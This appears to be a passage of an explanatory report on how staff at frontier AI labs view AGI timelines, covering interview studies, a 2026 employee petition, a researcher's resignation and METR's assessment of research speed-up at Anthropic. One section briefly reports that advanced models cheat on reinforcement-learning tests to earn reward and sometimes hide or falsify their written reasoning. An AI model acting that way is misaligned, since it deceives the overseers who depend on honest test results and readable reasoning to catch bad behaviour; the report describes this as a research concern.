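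Gains passed that ceiling in less than two years. Anthropic staff typically reported a fourfold increase in March 2026, and even if the real gain was only half that, it was well above the limit. One of Owen's sceptics had a stronger objection, that writing new code by hand shows a researcher which decisions to revisit when something goes wrong. If so, researchers who hand over the coding may get faster but understand their own experiments less.

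For the other study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked each to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee had joined the company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply the thinking available for research by 900, while computing power for experiments would grow at its usual rate. The interviewees then estimated how quickly the company would make a given amount of progress.

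| Researcher | Normal time, and time in the scenario | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

The highest estimate was 13 times the lowest, although everyone was asked about the same imaginary company. Most of the five researchers expected experiments to become the bottleneck, because extra thinking does not make a training run finish sooner. They disagreed about how far better planning could get around this. Researcher 5 thought that allocating people and computing power better would speed up a project by 5 percent, while researcher 3 estimated a speedup of 10 to 100 times.

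Leibowich and colleagues found all five interviewees through their own professional networks, and Forethought warns that their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their disagreement is more striking for that reason, because it shows that people with similar timelines can hold very different views of what happens once AI does the research. Those views matter to anyone deciding how urgent the next few years are. All five also emphasised their uncertainty. Field and colleagues asked different people different questions, so it is unclear from these interviews whether opinion changed between 2024 and 2025.

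### Newer accounts of lab researchers

There still seems to be no academic ethnography of a frontier lab, in which a researcher spends months watching people work. The nearest thing comes from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the AI industry from San Francisco. She has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, which she calls "AI ethnographies". She described them in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which took place on 4 June 2026, according to the host, Qureshi.

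Sun asked each researcher what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all had no idea, and most expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. They agreed on this despite a wide range of views about politics and AI. Sun added that it was not uncommon for lab researchers to think AI had roughly a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

Their more common reason for building it anyway was hope for a world without disease or drudgery. Others thought that somebody was bound to build AGI, so they might as well help it go better and own a share of the result. Sun also met influential people in the wider AI world who didn't care whether humans stayed in charge, or who preferred that AI take over, but Sun did not think this belief was common inside the labs.

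Sun has not said how many researchers took part, so it is unclear how many people "almost everyone" refers to, and some were friends or acquaintances. The conversations are better evidence that certain views exist at the labs than of how common they are. They do suggest that researchers can agree about jobs in the near term while disagreeing about nearly everything after that.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an academic ethnography of a neighbouring group, the AI safety community, which Ahmed and colleagues studied in 2024 through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and they warned that its members might come to think too much alike. Some lab employees belong to this community, but many do not, and forums attract people who like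 to argue in public.

Anthropic has done far more interviewing inside one company than any outsider. In August 2025, the month Field and colleagues began their interviews, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The survey and interviews covered their use of AI at work, not their expectations of AGI, and staff expressed both hope and concern about that use. The survey was not anonymous to the company, since the first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was the employee's name and the fourth was their team.

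## Disagreement within a single company

Field and colleagues did not name their interviewees' employers, but people who sign a petition or resign in protest usually name theirs, and many give a reason. In the second half of 2026, employees of the big labs signed petitions and resigned in protest, and some openly contradicted colleagues or their own chief executive.

### The wording of the July petition

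More employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* than took part in any other of these acts. The statement, published on 28 July 2026, is only a few sentences long. It says that AI could do great good, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It adds that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

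The text that AI staff signed contains no date. Its remark about being close describes what the companies believe and is qualified with "could". An engineer could sign it whether they expect automated AI research by Christmas or in 20 years. The signers also did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they wanted it to be possible to slow down later.

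Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the petition's wording was too soft. The phrase "emerging risks", for example, could cover anything from a model breaking into another company's computers to the end of humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to make it so, because more people could sign. The ambiguity also makes each signature less informative. Thezvi still takes the petition as unmistakable proof that many lab employees expect AI research to speed up soon and are terrified. Some signers wrote comments to that effect, but the text they all signed is much milder.

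Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* came quickly at first and then slowed. A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the organisers had verified people's identities. The website later showed 1,171 signers, and by 29 July Fortune (2026) was reporting more than 1,200. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August, so about 86 percent of them had signed on the first day.

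On the 28 July list, 533 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The remaining 18 came from smaller labs and a few other companies. Thezvi noticed that xAI was missing.

### What a signature shows

Andrew Trask divided each company's signature count on the evening of 28 July by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces his figures. The table adds the other available headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI.

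| Company | Signatures | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July 2026) | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,300 (company filing, end of September 2026) | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July 2026) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | about 8,000 (plan for the end of 2026) | 4.4% |
| OpenAI | 350 | about 4,500 (press report, March 2026) | 7.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, July 2026) | 1.9% |

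LinkedIn seems to overcount, since its July figure for Anthropic is higher than the number the company reported two months later, after more hiring. If Anthropic grew steadily between December and September, it had about 4,700 employees in late July, and nearly 12 percent of them signed. The Google figure is also flawed because Trask appears to have divided signers from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. At least one signer works outside DeepMind, on security for Google Cloud's media customers.

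Each percentage is only a minimum for agreement, since people who didn't sign may still have agreed. Some may have refused because they found the petition as weak as Soares did, so those who didn't sign could include both the least and the most frightened employees.

Comparing the companies is also risky because the result depends on the headcounts used. Anthropic employees were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees by LinkedIn's headcounts, but only about a third more likely if OpenAI had 4,500 employees.

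Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Roughly a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and a sixth at OpenAI. Employer silence alone does not explain these differences, because fewer than a fifth of Meta's signers were anonymous, even though their chief executive was openly hostile to the idea.

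Turnout also depends on the subject. Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. On the July letter, OpenAI's signers outnumbered Google's by 330 to 191. The two letters therefore give opposite impressions of which workplace is more rebellious.

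### What the signers told each other

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* left public comments, which show far more disagreement than the shared text does. Only about six comments mention a number of years or "the next few years", and some of those report other people's views. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety tests at Meta, was unusual in giving a personal range for superhuman AI, 3 to 10 years.

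An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the labs is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, was less certain. Joseph wrote that models take over more of the team's work every month and have greatly increased its rate of progress, but did not know whether or where this would level off.

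Anthropic's signers also disagreed about how dangerous AI development already was. Jeremy Hadfield, a member of its technical staff, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but thought faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than people when nobody knows how to control it. She was much more alarmed than Hadfield, though one would expect the reverse if alarm came from working closely with the models.

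The OpenAI signers who commented disagree most about what to do. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI, thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, who works in robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Joseph Krisciunas was wary of both governments and the technology, and signed with mixed feelings. Another signer, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and looks forward to living alongside many superintelligences, according to thezvi.

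Some of the Google signers were cautious about the petition. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist, thought pacing AI could do more harm than good if governments handled it carelessly, but signed because a plan made in advance would be better than one made in a panic. An anonymous colleague favoured understanding AI before building more of it, even if the risk was very low.

### Meta's chief scientist and chief executive

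The clearest public disagreement between two leaders of the same company is at Meta. Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, signed the petition and wrote that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Zhao expected this to bring unprecedented risks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes an essay that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published on the same day, which presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI. According to Huxiu, Zuckerberg considered talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the greater danger.

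The two disagree about whether the main threat comes from AI itself or from the people who would control it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they also disagree about dates. Zuckerberg argues about who should have superintelligence, which he probably wouldn't do if he thought it was a century away. A survey that asked them only when they expect AGI might record them as agreeing.

Less senior Meta employees also held a range of views. One anonymous signer thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of the best models, but still feared attacks on hospitals and schools by weaker models. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, believed good outcomes were the most likely. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer, wrote that the risks of self-improving AI had already arrived.

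Fourteen of Meta's 62 signers (23 percent) left comments, compared with 4 percent of Anthropic's. Meta's signers may have felt a greater need to explain themselves because their chief executive opposed what they were signing. They were a small group, and their reasons cannot be taken to represent those of Meta's AI staff as a whole.

### Sales staff, recruiters and star researchers

People outside research also signed. At least nine of the signers from Anthropic and OpenAI had job titles in sales or "go-to-market" teams, including an account executive who sells to the public sector and the head of Anthropic's business with smaller companies. The *Pacing the Frontier* list also includes three recruiters, an OpenAI lawyer and the manager of a user operations team.

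These names show that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond the people who train models. They don't show whether it is less common among salespeople, because most signers gave no title or only "Member of Technical Staff". No one with a stated job in sales or recruiting left a comment, so these signers' reasons and their expectations about AGI are unknown. An account executive might have signed after months of private worry or because colleagues had, and might expect AGI in 2028 or in 2048.

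Senior people are much easier to observe. Amodei signed, as did several other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Thezvi thinks the biggest names signed at a far higher rate than the roughly 4 percent Trask counted among all staff at the three companies. This is plausible, but it wouldn't mean that seniority makes people more worried, because organisers have good reason to approach famous scientists first, and they risk less by signing.

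*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) explains that elite researchers have unusual power over their employers. Very few others can do their jobs, some researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and their companies let them argue freely on X. Researchers and other staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. People close to the companies gave more of the credit to executives, who they said had adapted to a political backlash and to safety incidents.

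Even star researchers cannot say whatever they like, and OpenAI fired three safety employees the day before that article appeared. But a recruiter with the same views would have less protection and a smaller audience. Public accounts of what "the staff" think therefore rely heavily on a few researchers whom the company badly wants to keep.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the July list without leaving a comment, so nothing in his signature distinguished him from more relaxed colleagues who had also signed. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned and left the industry.

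Coxon was 27 and had spent three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He worked on pretraining. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic raced because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab.

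Coxon wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his further claim that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but express fear in private. PBS attributed the belief only to "some" people working on AI. That wording is safer because, although Coxon knew two companies well, each had thousands of employees, and he had no way of knowing what most of them thought.

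The whistleblower told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This is good evidence that he was sincere, and it makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing, but it doesn't show that his views were typical of employees. If anything, someone who gives up equity over a belief probably holds it more strongly than colleagues who stay.

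Several of those colleagues did endorse his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon, who left Anthropic, was more critical and had written that neither company was acting responsibly. Their time frames also differed, since Coxon wrote about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next ten years.

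Hubinger's figure depends on both how soon he expects powerful AI and how dangerous he thinks it would be. The chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is the chance that AI capable of doing so arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone before the ten years are up. One colleague might think such AI 95 percent likely to arrive and give it slightly more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Another might give it only a 20 percent chance of arriving, but a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if it did. Both would report a risk of about 10 percent, though only the first expects such AI within the decade. The only thing Hubinger's answer implies about timing is that he sees more than a 10 percent chance of sufficiently powerful AI within ten years.

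### Arguments over unreleased models

By November, the argument inside the labs had moved to models that already existed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. The Axios report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

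The worry has two main technical sources. Labs improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced misleading reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems. Others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models. A third group takes a middle position and would restrict the strongest models to internal use.

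These positions are weak evidence about timelines. Internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so the argument did not depend on AGI having arrived.

The report is good evidence that serious people at both labs hold these opposing views, but Mills uses the word "many" without reporting how many people held each one. Some sources worked outside the two companies, and even if all two dozen had been employees, they would be well under one percent of the combined staff.

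Employees of more than one company also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Coxon had said almost the opposite, that senior people are more frightened than they admit. Both accounts may be accurate about different executives. In September Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The employees may also object more to what executives do than to what they believe, since some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and pointed to its own delays in training.

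### Whether most employees hold strong views at all

Employees who sign open letters, resign or talk to reporters have opinions strong enough to act on. In an online discussion, an OpenAI employee suggested that most of their colleagues do not feel that strongly, and guessed that a majority of people at the labs do not take their leaders' warnings about extinction seriously. Another participant was baffled that people who work on the same projects and see the same evidence could reach such different conclusions without trying to settle the matter, and wondered whether there was a taboo against discussing it.

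The employee thought no taboo was needed to explain this. In the employee's view, most people see work as just a job and care about their pay, colleagues and families. Few Amazon employees, similarly, have firm opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year, so recruits from Google or Amazon could cluster together and keep their old employer's culture.

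One participant objected that AI differs from delivery drones because it could upend the lives of the people building it. Another replied that people can be affected by something without having an opinion about it, let alone acting on one, and that many give little thought to things that could ruin them.

A stronger objection was that indifference at OpenAI might be the result of years of departures rather than the natural state of any large firm. The same employee had said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that others leave because they are stressed or feel sidelined. Someone else suggested that worried employees may stay because they think a powerful, well-meaning company can reduce the danger, and that a worse one would replace it if it failed. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these employees from colleagues who had never thought about the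 danger.

The employee who made the guess was well placed to observe one company, but gave no figures when another participant asked what it was based on. The guess was also about danger, so it isn't direct evidence of when employees expect AGI. The petition can't be used to test the guess, since both indifferent employees and busy supporters would not have signed. Staff surveys don't resolve the question either, because people without a settled view can still choose an answer.

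Employees who think AGI is far away are the hardest to find, because nobody organises petitions about slow progress and a resignation over it would not make the news. In Anthropic's August survey, roughly 120 employees apparently did not expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. An outsider would learn more from their reasons than from another hundred petition signatures, but the company published only the share of respondents who gave that answer.

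## Whether insiders' expectations deserve extra weight

Most of the Anthropic employees who answered the company's August 2026 survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. An outsider might respond by expecting such a capability sooner, because the staff presumably know things that outsiders don't. Or they might ignore the result, because a company that builds AI is bound to employ many people with high expectations of it.

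The argument for giving lab employees' expectations extra weight has three premises: lab employees use unreleased models and see internal data, people who see such evidence forecast AI more accurately, and lab employees expect AGI sooner than most other experts do. The conclusion is that everyone else should move their timelines at least part of the way towards the employees'.

The argument for ignoring insiders' expectations is that employees would expect AGI soon whether it was five years away or fifty. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a lab and to stay there. While they stay, they own shares in the company and hear its leaders' views every day. On this view, outsiders can learn nothing from employees' timelines about when AGI will arrive.

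Both arguments assume that lab staff have shorter timelines than other experts. That is likely, but no representative survey has shown it.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result.

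The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

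METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Staff therefore have important evidence that the public cannot check. But METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

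Access also varies within the company. Most Anthropic employees can use new models internally, including some the company never releases. It is unclear how many also see the training metrics and internal forecasts that METR saw, and a salesperson may know little about either.

An early look at a model should change a forecast only if the model is better or worse than expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. That change is modest, but it made it much harder to argue that AI had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, as a sceptic looking only at public models still could.

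METR's change of mind is some of the best support for the argument from private evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After seeing the data, most of the team settled on a figure close to the one in Anthropic's private risk report, just below two times. Anthropic's hiring cannot explain this change, because the team did not work for Anthropic.

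The team had some conflicts of interest, though. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising the redactions.

### What outsiders can find out without access

Outsiders can test released models, and on some questions they reach much the same answer as insiders. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Inside Anthropic, METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the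 most important parts of model training, but researchers there described "signs of life" that an outsider would have missed.

The pace of progress is harder to judge from outside. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that early 2026 implied eightfold growth for the year. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's own growth rate changed.

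Experiments can also understate how much AI helps. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower. It started a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) judged the results unreliable. Many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If they were the ones who gained most from AI, the trial would underestimate the benefit. An outsider who relied on the most careful published experiments could easily have concluded that AI was helping less than it was.

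### Why insiders at different labs disagree

Google DeepMind also has private evidence and reached a different conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

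Both findings could be correct, since Anthropic may have sped up more. Engineers at the two companies who trusted their own company's data would then disagree about how fast AI was advancing, without either being mistaken. DeepMind's leaders do not seem to have settled on one account either. In an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of those leaders, called the use of AI to help build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

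AGI will have arrived once any one company builds it, so the faster lab matters more for timelines. Steady progress at Google doesn't refute an Anthropic employee who expects AGI in 2029. But the difference between the labs makes it misleading to talk about "what insiders know" as if they all knew the same things.

### From the pace of research to a date for AGI

Predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing both how fast AI is improving and how far it has left to go. Suppose someone thinks AGI is ten years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles and stays doubled, they should expect it in five years. A speed-up of 1.3 times would make it 7.7 years, and a speed-up of three times would make it 3.3. But someone who thinks AGI is 60 years away at the old pace can accept METR's central estimate of a doubling and still expect to wait 30 years.

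They may not accept even that much of a change. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and many sceptics think the hard part is having original ideas or coping with messy problems. *When AI Builds AI*, a Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report on its July 2025 workshop, describes the same split between observers who see the labs' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is on the way and others who consider it a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

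Daily experience at a lab can mislead people too. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. The average answer in October was about 12-fold, but METR considered this only loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

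Even if the figure of 12 was accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. If 55 percent of the research process goes 12 times faster and the other 45 percent, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as ever, the whole process is only twice as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast. An employee who judged AI's progress by how quickly they finished their own tasks would probably expect AGI too soon.

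Insiders' views deserve the most extra weight on what the newest models can do and how quickly they are improving. Insiders have less advantage in predicting AGI, which also depends on obstacles nobody has reached yet.

### The record of past forecasts

If private evidence helps people forecast AI, those who have it should have a better record. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

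This order fits the argument from private evidence, because the people closest to the models made the smallest errors. But company leaders are unrepresentative of their staff, so the scoring doesn't show how well an ordinary researcher or recruiter at a lab would have done. The leaders are a handful of people who see more than almost any employee, and their job includes persuading investors and recruits that the company will succeed. They also influence some of what they predict. For example, a chief executive who forecasts the company's revenue can set its prices and hire more salespeople.

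Todd's results also cover a single period in which AI kept beating expectations. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have looked well informed, whatever they knew. Todd was more bullish than most but still predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. A period in which AI fell short of expectations would better distinguish informed forecasters from enthusiastic ones.

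### Joining, staying and owning shares

In 2023, Conjecture reported that its staff expected AGI soon. One reader argued that they would have given much the same answers whether or not AGI was near. The company's founder had set it up to work on AI safety in a world where AGI was near, and organisations probably attract people who agree with their leaders. The reader thought similar answers from Facebook's AI staff would have been much stronger evidence.

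A made-up example shows how much this can matter. An outsider gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030, then learns that most of a company's staff expect it by then. If the company recruits believers, such a majority might be 95 percent likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and 90 percent likely if it isn't. The news should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 31 percent. If the company ignores such views when hiring, those figures might be 60 and 20 percent, and the estimate should rise to 56 percent.

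The frontier labs probably lie between these two cases. Many people joined Anthropic for its safety mission, and Field and colleagues' interviews include remarks about "deep believers" joining the labs. But the labs also hire accountants and salespeople, and if most people at OpenAI see work as just a job, as one employee there said, then belief doesn't decide who stays. A survey of Google's engineers should be discounted less than one of Anthropic's earliest employees.

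Agreement between labs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people move from one to another. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "insular development ecosystem", and its account of the personnel includes the founding of xAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Tomek Korbak went the other way. If people learned their ideas from the same colleagues, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two employees had a correlation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 forecasts would be about as reliable as the average of five independent ones, and asking another thousand people would barely help.

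Money could distort beliefs further. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, treats AGI as a promise of civilisational change so distant and vague that nobody can check it, which keeps attention and investment coming. The paper is theoretical and draws on the statements of leaders and companies, so it provides little evidence of what an engineer privately believes. The theory also fits vague promises better than dated ones, because someone who predicts AGI by 2028 can be proved wrong in 2029, unless they change what counts as AGI.

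Fletcher and Khan call AI companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments", because each company's wording draws attention to certain abilities and supports its business model. Companies' incentives can also favour a later date for AGI. Leaked documents show that Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and Fletcher and Khan think a contractual threshold of this kind may reward companies for postponing the announcement.

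Anthropic's August risk report is also some evidence against the idea that labs exaggerate. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which a company trying to exaggerate would probably have presented to the public as "about two". Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

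But a company may want to understate a speed-up that its own safety policy treats as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't correct for these incentives by discounting everything a lab announces by the same amount.

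In *Import AI 407*, Jack Clark (2025) was perplexed that the industry's alarming statements about AI did not attract more attention, and that some people took them for "galaxy brained marketing". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral witness. Belsunces Gonçalves would reply that warnings can also serve investors, who can then present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. That would not explain the beliefs of Coxon, who gave up his equity, though he may still have picked them up from colleagues.

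### Why selection does not show that the staff are wrong

If selection fully explained why lab employees expect AGI soon, their opinion would not be evidence for or against an early date. An outsider who had moved their forecast from 2045 to 2035 because of what lab staff believe should return to 2045 rather than push it back further to 2055.

Selection also affects opinion outside the labs. If believers in near-term AGI leave universities for the labs, the professors who remain will be more sceptical on average than professors used to be, even if nobody has changed their mind. The academics' scepticism would then deserve less weight too.

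People can also join a lab because they have noticed something true. Someone might have joined OpenAI in 2019 because they expected larger language models to become far more capable, and they would have been right. A hiring process that favours such people would produce a staff with unusual opinions and a good record of prediction.

Selection explains why employees' timelines are short better than it explains why they change. If the same people bring their predicted dates for AGI forward by three years in one autumn, their reasons for joining cannot be the whole explanation. A change in the company-wide average is less informative at a company like Anthropic, where most of the staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous ten months, because the new arrivals may have changed the average.

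### Forecasts that could settle the question

A lab could investigate where its employees' timelines come from by asking new hires for theirs on their first day, before they see any internal models. If new hires already gave the same dates as long-serving colleagues, selection would be the most likely explanation. If they gave later dates at first and moved toward their colleagues' dates over the following months, they would be responding either to evidence or to the people around them.

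Telling whether insiders' forecasts reflect private evidence or social pressure requires comparing employees who hear the same talks from leaders but see different evidence. If private evidence matters, researchers who work with a surprising new model should change their forecasts before salespeople who have not used it. They should also predict later dates when a training run goes worse than expected. Social pressure could explain a steady drift towards the chief executive's view, but it would not easily explain forecasts that moved in both directions as results came in.

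Employees who leave a lab lose their inside access and their daily contact with believers in near-term AGI at the same time, though many keep their shares. A lab could ask them when they expect AGI on their last day and again a year later, then compare those who had sold their shares with those who hadn't. The answers would need careful interpretation, because some people leave when they stop believing in the company and others, like Coxon, leave when they become too frightened to stay.

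The forecasts should also include questions with answers due within a year, such as scores on a new test or the length of tasks AI can complete. An outside body could keep the forecasts sealed until they no longer revealed commercial secrets, then score them against forecasts outsiders made on the same day. In 2027, Anthropic could again survey the 1,334 employees who answered its August survey, along with those who have left, and publish the results by job and length of service.

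## How long people at the labs work

No frontier lab appears to have published measured working hours for its staff. The public figures come from employees who spoke to reporters, from executives, and from people who wrote about their own jobs. Most fall between 60 and 100 hours a week. The figures differ because "hours a week" can mean several things, and probably also because people at the labs work very different amounts.

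### Usual weeks, sprints and time on call

A person's usual week is the number of hours they work when no deadline is close. They may work longer for days or weeks during a sprint, the push before a release. Someone on call may be at home or asleep but has to respond if a system breaks. Staff may not always work the number of hours their managers ask for.

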